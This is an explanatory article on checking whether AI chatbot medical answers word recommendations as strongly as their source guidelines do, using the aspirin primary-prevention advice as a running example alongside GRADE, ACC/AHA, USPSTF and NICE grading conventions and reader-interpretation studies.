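# Checking whether AI medical advice is worded as strongly as the guideline behind it

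## How guidelines grade recommendations, and what a strength check compares

Clinical practice guidelines are documents in which expert panels advise clinicians on tests and treatments. Most panels grade each recommendation by how firmly they stand behind it, and many also grade the quality of the supporting research. They choose verbs to match the strength of the recommendation, so "should" goes with one grade and "may be reasonable" with another. Patients and doctors now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, medical questions, and the answers often rest on guidelines. An answer can name the right drug for the right patient and still change "might be considered" to "you should take". A verifier, an automated check that compares a claim in an answer with its guideline source, has to catch this change in strength as well as a wrong drug or dose. To do that, it needs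 a definition of strength, and guideline organisations use several.

### One recommendation on aspirin

In 2019 the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) published joint advice on primary prevention (preventing a first heart attack or stroke in people without known cardiovascular disease). One recommendation, reproduced in *Aspirin in Primary Prevention*, is that low-dose aspirin (75 to 100 mg a day) "might be considered" for "select adults 40 to 70 years of age" who are at higher cardiovascular risk but not at higher bleeding risk. The panel graded this recommendation Class 2b (IIb in the older notation), Level A.

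Those labels measure different things. The *2019 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Arnett, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2019) defines the class as the strength of the recommendation, based on how large and certain the benefit is in proportion to the risk. The level rates the research by its type, quantity and consistency. The aspirin advice is Class 2b, the weakest class that still favours an action. Its evidence is rated Level A, the highest level, which the ACC and AHA reserve for high-quality evidence from more than one randomised trial, or for meta-analyses of such trials.

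Aspirin stops platelets from clumping, which lowers the risk of clots and raises the risk of bleeding, particularly in the gut. Older trials supported its use in people at elevated cardiovascular risk, but newer ones, in which patients also had modern treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, showed less overall benefit. Arnett and colleagues still estimated that fewer people must take aspirin to prevent one cardiovascular event than to cause one bleed, though the gap had narrowed. One patient may accept a slight excess risk of serious bleeding to avoid a heart attack, while another may think the two risks about equal and prefer to work on blood pressure or smoking. There were plenty of trials, but they showed a narrow margin that sensible people weigh differently, so the panel kept aspirin in Class 2b for this age group and out of Class 3, the class for advice against.

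Under two companion recommendations, aspirin "should not be administered on a routine basis" to adults over 70 (Class 3, Level B-R, meaning moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials) and should not be given to adults of any age at increased risk of bleeding (Class 3, Level C-LD, meaning limited data).

The 2b recommendation is seven years old and still appears to be current. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC Scientific Statement Guides Use of Antiplatelet Therapy in Managing ASCVD* (2026) announced new consensus advice that covers aspirin for primary prevention, and the list of its key recommendations at Guideline Central (2026) repeats "might be considered" for the same ages and balance of risks. That list gives no class or level, so anyone checking an answer against it would have the wording but not the grade. The American Heart Association's page on the 2026 *Guideline on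 the Management of Dyslipidemia* still lists the 2019 guideline as recommended reading. The 2019 guideline's cholesterol advice is more dated, since it came from a 2018 guideline and the 2026 dyslipidemia guideline covers the same topic.

Other panels read the evidence differently. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which grades preventive care for people without symptoms, revised its aspirin advice in 2022. According to *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the decision to start aspirin "should be an individual one" for adults aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more (grade C), and adults of 60 or older should not start it (grade D). For a 65-year-old with high cardiovascular risk and no special risk of bleeding, an answer that faithfully follows the ACC and AHA contradicts the USPSTF, so a verifier can only check strength against a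 named source.

People who summarise this recommendation already change its strength. Cardiovascular Business' *Primary prevention guideline downgrades aspirin, highlights social determinants* uses "may be reasonable", which is harmless because the ACC and AHA also use that phrase for Class 2b. I.M. Matters' *New guideline recommends low-dose aspirin for many fewer patients* (2019) opens with the statement that aspirin "should be considered" only in adults with the highest cardiovascular risk and the lowest bleeding risk. The "should" strengthens the advice but the "only" restricts it, so readers could disagree about whether this wording is stronger. NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2026 statement uses "is recommended", a Class 1 phrase, for people aged 40 to 70, straight after a sentence on aspirin's limited net benefit. Even the 2019 panel used a second wording, writing in its take-home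 messages that aspirin "should be used infrequently" in routine primary prevention.

### GRADE and its two scales

Many guideline panels outside American cardiology use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group has developed since 2000. GRADE rates the evidence and the recommendation separately. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls this separation the system's defining feature and says earlier grading schemes caused confusion by merging the two.

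Certainty of evidence, which GRADE also calls quality of evidence, describes how close an estimated effect is likely to be to the true effect. *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer* gives the usual definitions of its four levels. At high certainty, the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it might well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is. In the American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment*, randomised trials start near the top of the scale and observational studies near the bottom. Raters then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies answered a somewhat different question), imprecision or publication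 bias. They can raise it for a large effect, a response that grows with the dose, or likely confounding that would have hidden the effect.

Certainty ratings apply first to individual outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of statins for people at high cardiovascular risk, where the evidence was high quality for heart attack, stroke and adverse effects but only moderate for coronary death. They rate the evidence as a whole high because the fall in heart attacks and strokes would persuade most people, whatever the figure for coronary death. A strength check would therefore need to give different verdicts to an answer that claims strong proof of fewer strokes and one that claims strong proof of fewer coronary deaths, even though both concern the same drug and recommendation.

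Recommendation strength describes the panel's confidence that the desirable effects of an action outweigh the undesirable ones across the patients the recommendation is meant for. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, treat strength as a continuum, which GRADE divides into strong for, weak for, weak against and strong against. Some panels disliked "weak" because readers confused it with weak evidence or felt free to ignore the advice, so GRADE also allows "conditional", "discretionary" and "qualified". "Conditional" has become the usual choice.

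Panels reserve a strong recommendation for choices they expect practically every informed person to make. Andrews and colleagues give the example of folate before and during pregnancy, which prevents a catastrophic birth defect, costs little and has no proven adverse effects. A conditional recommendation means that most informed people would choose the action but a substantial number would not. For this grade, Andrews and colleagues give the example of chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. Most women would accept it, but an appreciable number would decline because they judge the small possible gain in survival not worth the side effects.

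For clinicians, a strong recommendation means that most patients should receive the treatment, so the consultation can focus on helping them keep to it. A conditional one calls for a longer conversation, perhaps with a decision aid, so that the choice fits the patient's values. Policy makers can usually adopt a strong recommendation as policy and measure hospitals by it. They should not do this with a conditional one, though they may measure whether patients received proper information and help in deciding. An AI answer that words a conditional recommendation as a strong one removes a decision that the panel meant to leave with the patient.

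Schünemann and colleagues warn that nobody should treat recommendations as dictates, because some patients will always have circumstances that no guideline covers. "Must" is therefore normally too strong, even for a strong GRADE recommendation.

### What moves a panel from evidence to strength

Schünemann and colleagues list four factors that affect the strength of a recommendation. A large gap between desirable and undesirable effects and high certainty in the evidence both favour a strong recommendation. A conditional one is more likely when patients' values vary widely or the panel does not know them. High cost also counts against a strong recommendation. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) keep the same factors but rank them. A panel that takes the individual patient's perspective gives priority to the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, together with certainty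 and values. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most when the panel decides for a population.

A recommendation can be weak even when the certainty of the evidence is high, as with the blood thinner warfarin. After the first months of treatment, a patient who has had a first deep vein thrombosis without an obvious cause must decide whether to stay on the drug long term. High-quality trials show that continuing prevents further clots but causes more bleeding and considerable inconvenience. Patients will choose differently, so Schünemann and colleagues conclude that panels should offer a weak recommendation despite the high-quality evidence. The aspirin recommendation follows the same pattern.

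A panel's values can even reverse the direction of its recommendation. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels within one guideline project that relied on the same trial of clopidogrel against aspirin in patients with arterial disease. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it placed a relatively high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The peripheral vascular disease panel recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large expense for a small gain. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given each panel's stated values.

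A verifier therefore cannot work out a recommendation's strength from the evidence alone and has to read the strength the panel assigned. Guyatt and colleagues advise panels to make strong recommendations generally only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. In practice, panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence. A recommendation can also be conditional even when certainty is high.

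### Four conventions for the words

The wording of a recommendation can leave its strength unclear unless there is a convention for what the words mean. *What is GRADE?*, by the GRADE Working Group, gives the example of advice that patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, "should be treated". This could mean that all of them definitely should be treated, or that they probably should be and some need not be. To avoid this ambiguity, organisations have tied certain phrases to certain grades. The table shows the conventions used by GRADE, the ACC and AHA, the USPSTF, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England.

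| | GRADE | ACC/AHA | USPSTF | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in favour | "we recommend", "clinicians should" | Class 1: "is recommended", "is indicated", "should be performed" | Grades A and B: "recommends" | "offer", "measure", "refer" |
| Intermediate | None | Class 2a: "is reasonable", "can be useful" | None | None |
| Weak, in favour | "we suggest", "clinicians might", "we conditionally recommend" | Class 2b: "may be reasonable", "might be considered" | Grade C: "recommends selectively offering" | "consider" |
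| Against | Strong: "we recommend against"; conditional: "we suggest against" | Class 3, no benefit: "is not recommended"; Class 3, harm: "should not be administered" | Grade D: "recommends against" | "do not offer" |
| No recommendation | Possible, but GRADE discourages it | No class; "effectiveness is uncertain" falls under 2b | Grade I: evidence "is insufficient" | No set verb |
| Certainty of evidence | Separate rating, high to very low | Separate level: A, B-R, B-NR, C-LD or C-EO | Part of the letter grade | Not in the verb |

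The columns don't match well. The ACC and AHA use "may be reasonable", but GRADE does not. Within the ACC/AHA scale, "is reasonable" (Class 2a) and "may be reasonable" (Class 2b) differ only in the verb.

Class 2a has no GRADE equivalent. The ACC and AHA call it moderate, with benefit well above risk, while GRADE has no grade between strong and conditional. If a verifier with only two grades counts 2a as strong, it passes an answer that says "should" when the panel wrote only "is reasonable". If it counts 2a as conditional, it misses an answer that weakens a 2a recommendation to 2b. It is better to keep the source's own scale and merge grades only where the answer's wording is too vague to distinguish them.

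The same word can signal different strengths in different grading scales. "Offer" is NICE's verb for a strong recommendation, as *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* explains, but it marks a weak one in a USPSTF grade C statement. BMJ Best Practice's *Primary prevention* paraphrases the USPSTF advice on statins as saying that adults with a cardiovascular risk factor and a ten-year risk of 10% or more "should be started on a statin", and those between 7.5% and 10% "may selectively be offered" one. "Should be considered" can also mislead. It does not appear in the ACC/AHA scale, but the European Society of Cardiology uses it for its Class IIa, one step above the class it words as "may be considered".

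A verifier also can't rely on keyword searches. The USPSTF's grade C advice on aspirin contains "should", but only to say that the patient should decide individually. A search for "recommend" would also match "we conditionally recommend". Knowing the publisher is not enough either, because the AHA uses class numbers in its joint guidelines with the ACC, but GRADE's "we recommend" and "we suggest" in the terminology table for its resuscitation material. Some documents make this easy, such as the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which prints a key that ties "we recommend" to strong and "we suggest" to conditional. These conventions show what panels mean by a word, but readers often understand the words differently.

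The USPSTF letter grades pose another difficulty because each combines the size of the net benefit with the certainty about it. Grade B covers both high certainty of a moderate net benefit and moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one, so the verifier can't tell the certainty from the letter. GRADE and the ACC/AHA system each provide a separate rating for the evidence. However, an ACC/AHA level corresponds only roughly to a GRADE certainty rating, because the level mainly records the type and number of studies.

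A grade I is the absence of a recommendation, not one step below a weak recommendation. The USPSTF gives it when it judges the evidence insufficient to weigh benefits against harms, and it advises neither for nor against. GRADE panels may also decline to recommend. Schünemann and colleagues accept three grounds: confidence in the effects so low that any advice would be speculation, a trade-off too closely balanced to decide, or options whose drawbacks differ so much that "typical" preferences mean little. Their example of the third is adults with thalassemia major, an inherited blood disorder, who can choose a transplant that may cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death, or continue with transfusions. Even so, GRADE urges panels to make a recommendation where they can, on the view that clinicians have to advise their patients anyway. The same limited evidence could therefore lead to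 a conditional recommendation from a GRADE panel and a grade I from the USPSTF. An answer misreports a grade I if it says "not recommended", which is advice against, or "may be considered", which is advice in favour.

### Obligation and likelihood

Strength and certainty also correspond to two kinds of language. Deontic language is about what someone ought to do or may do. Epistemic language is about how likely or how certain something is. The 2026 ACC statement, in Guideline Central's list, has an example of each within a few lines, both built on the same verb:

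- Deontic: for patients at high cardiovascular risk and low bleeding risk, "aspirin may be considered for primary prevention".
- Epistemic: "Aspirin may be effective in primary prevention of cardiovascular events".

The deontic "aspirin may be considered" permits an action, while the epistemic "aspirin may be effective" reports a possible fact. A panel could write the second and still advise against aspirin if it thought the bleeding outweighed the effect. "Should" is ambiguous in the same way, because "you should take aspirin" gives advice and "the drug should work within an hour" makes a prediction. A verifier that only checks for "may" in both texts could accept "aspirin may be effective" as a faithful report of "aspirin may be considered", although the recommendation is missing. It could also mistake an epistemic hedge for a weak recommendation. For example, "You should take aspirin,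 which may prevent a heart attack" gives strong advice but makes a cautious claim about the effect.

### What the verifier compares

Most systems for checking AI text against a source begin by splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. "You should take aspirin, because trials prove that it prevents heart attacks" becomes one claim about what to do and another about what trials have proved. A verifier can then use an entailment model or an LLM judge to compare each claim with the source. An entailment model takes two texts and labels the second as true, false or undetermined, assuming the first is true. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Designers can ask an LLM judge about strength directly,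 whereas a standard entailment model can output only its three labels.

A claim and a recommendation can be compared for strength only if they concern the same patients and the same action. Here, the patients are adults aged 40 to 70 with higher cardiovascular risk and no increased bleeding risk, and the action is taking low-dose aspirin for primary prevention. The alternative to the action also matters. Andrews and colleagues point out that advice to measure urine volume every hour in acute renal failure may differ in strength depending on whether the alternative is measuring it every two hours or once a day.

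A guideline's recommendation can be written as a triple (*d*, *s*, *c*), where *d* is the direction (for, against or none), *s* is the strength on the source's own scale, and *c* is the certainty of the evidence. For the aspirin recommendation, the triple is (for, Class 2b, Level A). The verifier fills in a second triple from the answer, leaves blank whatever the answer does not express, and compares the two entry by entry. Some invented sentences, addressed to a 55-year-old who fits the recommendation, illustrate the possible verdicts.

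| Sentence in the answer | Direction | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should take low-dose aspirin every day." | Matches | Too strong | Not stated |
| "Aspirin might be worth considering, though hardly anyone has studied it." | Matches | Matches | Too low |
| "You should not take aspirin." | Reversed | No comparison | Not stated |
| "Several large trials have tested aspirin for people like you." | Not stated | Not stated | Matches |
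| "Aspirin is an option to discuss; large trials show a small benefit and some bleeding." | Matches | Matches | Matches |

A single score would hide most of this. A check could rank GRADE's four categories from strong against (1) to strong for (4) and measure how far the answer has moved. Changing "we suggest" to "we recommend" would then count as one step, and so would changing "we suggest" to "we suggest against", although the first error exaggerates the panel's advice and the second reverses it. Combining strength and certainty in one score would also hide errors. An answer that tells the 55-year-old to take aspirin and adds that the evidence is poor overstates the strength of the recommendation and understates the certainty of the evidence, and on an averaged scale the two errors could cancel out.

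The check needs a separate rule for blank entries, where an answer doesn't indicate strength or certainty. Most short answers give advice without commenting on the evidence, and leaving out the certainty doesn't misstate it. Omitting the strength is harder to excuse when the user has asked what to do, because a bare list of options can leave out a recommendation that the panel made firmly.

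## What readers take "should", "suggest" and "may" to mean

A guideline panel writes "should" or "may be considered" to show a recommendation's grade, but many readers never see the table that defines those words. Researchers have asked doctors, guideline writers and a few members of the public what they take these words to mean. Their responses limit how finely a verifier can judge the wording of an AI answer. If readers can't tell "is reasonable" from "may be reasonable", an answer that swaps the two breaks the publisher's convention but gives its reader much the same advice.

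### How binding the words sound

The most direct measurement comes from Lomotan, Michel and colleagues (2010), in *How “Should” We Write Guideline Recommendations?* They invented a clinical scenario and wrote recommendations for it using 12 terms that express obligation or permission, including "must", "should", "may" and "is indicated". They invited all 1,332 people registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to take part, and 445 replied. Respondents used a slider from 0 ("no obligation") to 100 ("full obligation") to rate how much obligation they thought the guideline's authors intended.

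"Must" had a median rating of 100, the maximum, and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of 5, so about three-quarters of respondents rated it 95 or higher. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" a median of 33. The other terms, including "should", had medians between those of "must" and "may", with wide, overlapping ranges. Lomotan and colleagues concluded that readers can rank some of the terms by strength, but not the whole list.

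Only about a third of the people invited took part, and 57% of those had experience developing guidelines. The participants probably knew the conventions better than ordinary clinicians do, so a more typical group of readers might disagree more.

Guidelines seldom use "must", the one word on which these readers agreed. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, cite several surveys in which "must" conveyed the most obligation, including Nast, Sporbeck and colleagues' *Study of Perceptions of the Extent to Which Guideline Recommendations Are Binding* (2013). They add that panels usually avoid the word because it could imply a legal duty. Most recommendations therefore use words whose strength readers judge less consistently.

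### What doctors would do with strong and weak advice

A reader can rate a word correctly and still act on it in a way the panel did not intend. Akl, Guyatt and colleagues (2012) tested this in *“Might” or “suggest”?*, a randomised comparison of three pairs of phrases that GRADE panels use for strong and weak recommendations:

- "we recommend" and "we suggest"
- "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"
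- "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend"

The researchers invited 441 medical residents (doctors in specialist training) in Canada and the United States, and 341 responded. Each resident saw one strong and one weak recommendation in the assigned style and chose what they would do in response to each. The researchers then judged whether each choice suited the recommendation's strength.

No pair was clearly better than the others. Some did better for strong advice and some for weak, and the results also depended on whether the panel was recommending for or against the treatment. More worryingly, most residents responded to strong recommendations with actions that suited weak ones. This criticism came partly from insiders, since Guyatt and Schünemann, who both wrote guidance for GRADE, were among the authors.

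Griebenow and colleagues asked about the grades themselves instead of verbs. Between September 2021 and March 2022, 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland completed their online survey. It presented strong positive, weak positive, weak negative and strong negative recommendations, always in that order. For each one, participants chose between broad courses of action, such as treating all eligible patients, treating selected patients or only considering treatment. They also said how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat, or that they could not give a number.

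| Recommendation | Most common choice | Mean number treated out of 100 | Range within one standard deviation | Could not give a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | Treat all (87.3%) | 88.0 | 74 to 100 | 15.9% |
| Weak positive | Treat selected patients (47.2%) | 46.4 | 22 to 71 | 25.6% |
| Weak negative | Treat none (40.4%) | 19.0 | 0 to 41 | 26.3% |
| Strong negative | Treat none (88.6%) | 7.3 | 0 to 29 | 16.4% |

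Participants largely agreed about the strong recommendations but disagreed widely about the weak ones. Clinical experience made little difference. On average, physicians given a weak positive recommendation would have treated 45 of 100 patients, and students about 50.

Griebenow and colleagues take the spread as a sign that doctors do not understand weak recommendations well, but this is only partly convincing. A conditional recommendation is meant to lead to different choices for different patients, so a doctor who would treat half of them may have understood it. The survey also named no disease, drug or type of patient, and respondents who imagined different cases would give different numbers. Still, by GRADE's definition *most* informed patients would want the treatment, yet the average answer was below 50, and a quarter of the participants could not turn the recommendation into a number.

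The labels seem to have worked better for strong advice than the verbs did in the North American trial. The two studies differ in language, participants and questions, so comparing them can't prove that labels are better. But "this is a strong recommendation" plausibly leaves readers less to interpret than "clinicians should".

The German-language survey also tested words about evidence. Participants compared three statements about an imaginary drug: that it "causes" improved life expectancy, that it "is associated with" it, and that it "could" improve it. A group of heart journal editors had proposed "associated with" as the phrase for results from non-randomised studies, which usually can't establish cause and effect as firmly as randomised trials. Only about 51% of participants ranked that phrase below "causes", while about 94% ranked "could" below it. (Henrik Herrmann, one of the survey's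 authors, had co-written the proposal to use "could", though he did not design the questions.)

This result shows where a verifier should be more exact than its readers. If an answer changes "is associated with" to "causes", about half of these doctors and students might not notice, but the answer would still claim something the research had not shown. By contrast, the difference between "is reasonable" and "may be reasonable" depends only on a convention about what each phrase signals.

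### Vague advice and weak advice

Doctors also follow advice less often when it's unclear what they should do. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier study in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague or nonspecific recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. A recommendation is vague if the reader can't work out who should do what, or when. Weakness is different because it reflects the panel's limited confidence in the action, so the study doesn't show that weak wording halves compliance.

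How strongly a recommendation is worded is separate from how specific it is. "Patients should be offered the drug if clinically appropriate" is strong but vague, because the panel doesn't explain when the drug is appropriate. "Clinicians might offer 75 mg of aspirin a day to adults aged 40 to 59 whose ten-year risk is at least 10%" is weak but specific. A doctor can tell which patients and dose it covers, but is free to decide against it.

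The Dutch figures compare how often doctors followed different recommendations, and the vague ones may also have been harder to carry out or less convincing. Woolf and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence about the effect of vagueness. Doctors read descriptions of patients with back pain along with either specific or vague guidelines. Those given specific guidelines ordered electrodiagnostic tests, which measure nerve and muscle activity, more often when the tests were appropriate and less often when they were not.

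Vague wording sometimes reflects the evidence accurately. Woolf and colleagues give the example of cervical smears, which the evidence showed to be effective at any interval from one to three years. A panel that picked one interval would have sounded clearer but gone beyond the evidence. An AI answer can make the same mistake by changing "every one to three years" to "every year". Both versions may use "should", so a check that compares only modal verbs would miss the change. The verifier needs to compare details such as dose, timing and eligibility separately from the strength of the wording.

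Some vague phrases do affect the strength of a recommendation, though. "If clinically appropriate" leaves part of the decision to the doctor, so an answer that omits it gives the patient firmer advice than the guideline does.

### What patients make of the words

Almost all of this research concerns health professionals, but many people who ask chatbots for medical advice are patients. There are few studies of lay readers, and those discussed here do not test the sentences a chatbot would write, such as "you should take aspirin" or "you may want to consider aspirin".

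*Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (Akl, Maroun and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial with 84 members of the public at a community health education programme. The trial compared symbols with numbers and letters as ways to show a recommendation's grade. For strength, 74% understood the symbols correctly and only 14% understood the numbers. The trial did not test verbs such as "should" and "may", but it suggests that a chatbot that adds "Class 2b" to its advice without explaining it does little to help a patient understand how strong the recommendation is.

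Outside medicine, Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020) studied how English speakers recruited online judge words for social rules. In the first experiment, about 45 people ranked 23 terms by how strongly each prescribes an action, and a similar number ranked terms of prohibition. In the second, new participants gave ratings from 1 to 10. The average order was almost the same in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.98, so people do share a rough scale of obligation. But Malle found only about four distinguishable clusters of prescriptive terms above mere permission, and terms within a cluster overlapped.

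Malle's participants ranked "recommended" above "permitted" but well below "required" and "mandatory". In the American cardiology guidelines, "is recommended" marks the strongest class of recommendation. A patient could therefore read "recommended" as friendly advice when the panel meant that nearly everyone should have the treatment. This is only a possibility, because Malle asked about adjectives for community norms, and people may understand "recommended" differently when a doctor says it.

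### Overlapping bands of strength

These results suggest treating each phrase as a band of strength instead of a point. One way to define the band is as the middle half of readers' ratings, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. For a phrase *w*, call these limits *L*(*w*) and *U*(*w*). A phrase *v* is then clearly stronger than *w* if

*L*(*v*) > *U*(*w*),

that is, if the bottom of its band lies above the top of the other. When the bands overlap, readers may agree on which phrase is stronger on average, but many of them will place the two at the same level or in the opposite order.

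On Lomotan and colleagues' scale, the band for "must" runs from about 95 to 100, while half the respondents put "may" at 37 or below. A verifier can therefore safely object when an answer uses "must" where the guideline uses "may". The ratings don't justify an objection when "may" is swapped with "may consider", because the medians for those terms are only four points apart.

The difference between "should" and "may" is harder to judge. The major conventions give them different grades, and the German-language survey found a clear difference in behaviour between strong and weak labels, but the North American residents often treated strong wording as weak. A verifier can reasonably report a change from "may" to "should" as an overstatement because it contradicts the panel's stated meaning, but that doesn't mean every reader would act differently.

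Longer phrases may not be any easier to tell apart. Griebenow and colleagues checked whether doctors who chose "selected patients" would treat a different number of patients from those who would "only consider" treatment. The numbers tended to fall but overlapped too much for the extra wording to define distinct groups. A verifier that puts "for selected patients" and "may be considered" on separate steps of a scale would be making a finer distinction than these doctors did.

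The width of the bands also depends on what researchers measure. Malle separated his clusters with 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study has estimated the *average* reader's judgement and get narrower as more people take part. With 45 raters, the interval is about 0.6 standard deviations wide, while the middle half of a bell-shaped set of ratings spans about 1.35 standard deviations. Two phrases can therefore differ reliably on average even though individual readers often confuse them. Each chatbot answer goes to one reader, so the spread of individual ratings is the relevant width, and readers probably distinguish fewer than four levels.

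If the guideline includes a grade, the verifier knows how strong the panel meant the recommendation to be, and needs a band only for the answer's wording. The verifier can call the answer too strong if the whole band lies above the grade, and too weak if the whole band lies below it. If the grade falls inside the band, the wording alone does not show an error.

### Whether a printed key solves the problem

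Publishers could reduce the ambiguity by using the same verbs every time and printing a key to what they mean. Akl and colleagues found no clearly superior wording and asked guideline developers to make the link between words and strength explicit. A key is more useful to software than to a busy doctor, because a program can look it up every time. Where a publisher has a key and follows it, the verifier can treat even "is reasonable" and "may be reasonable" as different grades in the source.

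Guideline publishers do not always match their wording to the strength of a recommendation. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations Does Not Signal the Strength* examined 754 recommendations in 18 documents. "Should" was the most common modal verb, at 73.9%, though the panels had graded only 17.9% of the recommendations as strong. Nearly half were expert opinions or clinical principles, which fall outside the graded categories, so "should" often appeared in recommendations that had no grade. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* counted 42 different main verbs across 448 recommendations that rested at least partly on expert opinion. Woolf and colleagues cite an older sample of 1,275 recommendations from a US guideline database, 52.6% of which did not indicate their strength.

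The keys that guidelines use to define these words also contradict one another. *Flying blind?*, a review of advice on monitoring chronic diseases, compares guidelines from NICE with those in the register of the AWMF, the association of Germany's scientific medical societies. The AWMF's three grades translate as "should", "ought to" and "may be considered", while the review sorts NICE's recommendations into "must", "should" and "consider". "Should" is therefore the top grade in the German system but the middle one in NICE's. The reviewers could not grade one of the 60 German recommendations because its wording was too ambiguous. A key can also depend on how many experts agreed. In *Consensus Recommendations for Nutritional Intervention in Pediatric Oncology (Ages 4–18 Years)*, a Romanian panel reserved "we recommend" for advice that had the agreement of at least 90% of its experts and high-quality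 or consistent evidence. A GRADE panel could use the same words after a much closer vote.

Readers do not always understand strength labels, even when a key explains them. *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* describes several rounds of interviews about how to present recommendations. Most participants understood "strong" from the start, but some took "weak" to mean "a failure" or "less important" and said they would be less likely to follow such advice. The researchers added a sentence explaining that a weak recommendation applies to most patients but may depend on circumstances or values, but this did not help. They then tried a filled circle for strong and a faded one for weak. Most participants mistook the circles for bullet points or found them confusing or unnecessary. Symbols had helped the public in the 2007 trial,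 so their success seems to depend on the design and the audience.

Showing readers the evidence also does not replace giving them a recommendation. In *Do clinicians want recommendations*, fewer than half of the clinicians correctly interpreted summaries of the effects and the certainty of the research. Adding a recommendation made their intended actions more appropriate in two scenarios, both with strong recommendations.

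Some panels have gone further than a general key and explained each weak recommendation separately. *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* (Akl, Kennedy and colleagues, 2012) describes a World Health Organization guideline on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. The panel called its weaker recommendations "conditional" and stated the conditions for adopting each one. Based on their survey, Griebenow and colleagues similarly suggest that guidelines describe the patients most likely to benefit.

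A guideline's key defines its verbs, but someone who reads "aspirin may be reasonable for you" in a chatbot's answer doesn't have that key. The answer could instead state the grade in ordinary words, using GRADE's explanation for patients: most people in your situation would want this treatment, but many would not. That gives a verifier a more definite claim to check than a modal verb does. It is not known whether patients understand it better, and the oncology interviews are a reason not to assume they will.

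## Extracting the graded recommendation from the guideline

To judge an answer, a verifier needs the panel's grade, matched to the right patients and the right action. Developers can extract this information once per guideline, before anyone asks a chatbot a question, so a person has time to check it. The check is worthwhile because one wrong grade will distort the verdict on every answer about that recommendation.

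### From the document to a record

One way to start, described in *MedGuideX* (2026), is to split each guideline into chunks that contain complete recommendations. A language model then extracts each recommendation's target population, clinical condition, action, exceptions and, where available, evidence grade. *MedGuideX* discards near-duplicates and candidates that name no concrete action.

These filters suit the project's purpose of turning guidelines into decision rules that a computer can run, but they would remove information a strength check needs. A USPSTF grade I statement does not recommend any action, but the verifier needs it to catch an answer that turns "insufficient evidence" into advice. Two recommendations about the same drug for similar patients can also have different grades, as the ACC and AHA's aspirin recommendations do for people below and above 70.

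A record for a strength check also needs some extra fields. For the 2019 aspirin recommendation, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | ACC/AHA primary prevention guideline, United States, 2019 |
| Key wording | "might be considered" |
| Population | Adults aged 40 to 70 at higher cardiovascular risk, without increased bleeding risk |
| Action | Aspirin, 75 to 100 mg a day, to prevent a first heart attack or stroke |
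| Comparator | No aspirin (inferred) |
| Direction | For |
| Strength | Class 2b |
| Certainty | Level A |
| Basis for the strength | Printed label |
| Linked recommendations | Class 3 for routine use over 70; Class 3 at any age with increased bleeding risk |
| Status | In use; the ACC's 2026 statement repeats the wording |

The panel did not name a comparator, so the record marks "no aspirin" as an inference. Direction (for or against) has its own field because a GRADE strength does not include it, although an ACC/AHA class number does. The linked recommendations stop the verifier from applying Class 2b to a 72-year-old.

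Strength and certainty should come from the printed label if there is one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) compiles 2,581 AHA recommendations with their classes and levels, converted to a uniform scale. That scale puts "no benefit" and "harm" together in Class III and reduces the evidence levels to A, B and C. A verifier that used it could not flag an answer that describes a harmful treatment as merely useless, so it is better to store the label exactly as printed.

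If a recommendation has no strength label, the next best evidence is the guideline's own explanation of what its verbs mean, followed by the wording alone. The record should note which evidence was used, because a grade inferred from a verb deserves less trust than a labelled one.

### How accurately a language model extracts strength

The largest test of this kind of extraction comes from Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The guidelines were published between 2015 and August 2025 by organisations in nine countries and regions and by two international bodies.

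The researchers first converted each document to plain text and cut whatever exceeded the model's input limit. They then prompted GPT-4o to copy each recommendation word for word and fill in its strength, context, action and goal. The model could infer most missing details from the surrounding text, but for strength it had to write "(none)" unless the document explicitly linked a grade to the recommendation. This rule is sensible because it discourages the model from inferring a grade from the verb. The format is less suitable for a verifier because it combines strength and evidence level in one field, as in "Grade A evidence, strongly recommended", and has no field for comparator or direction.

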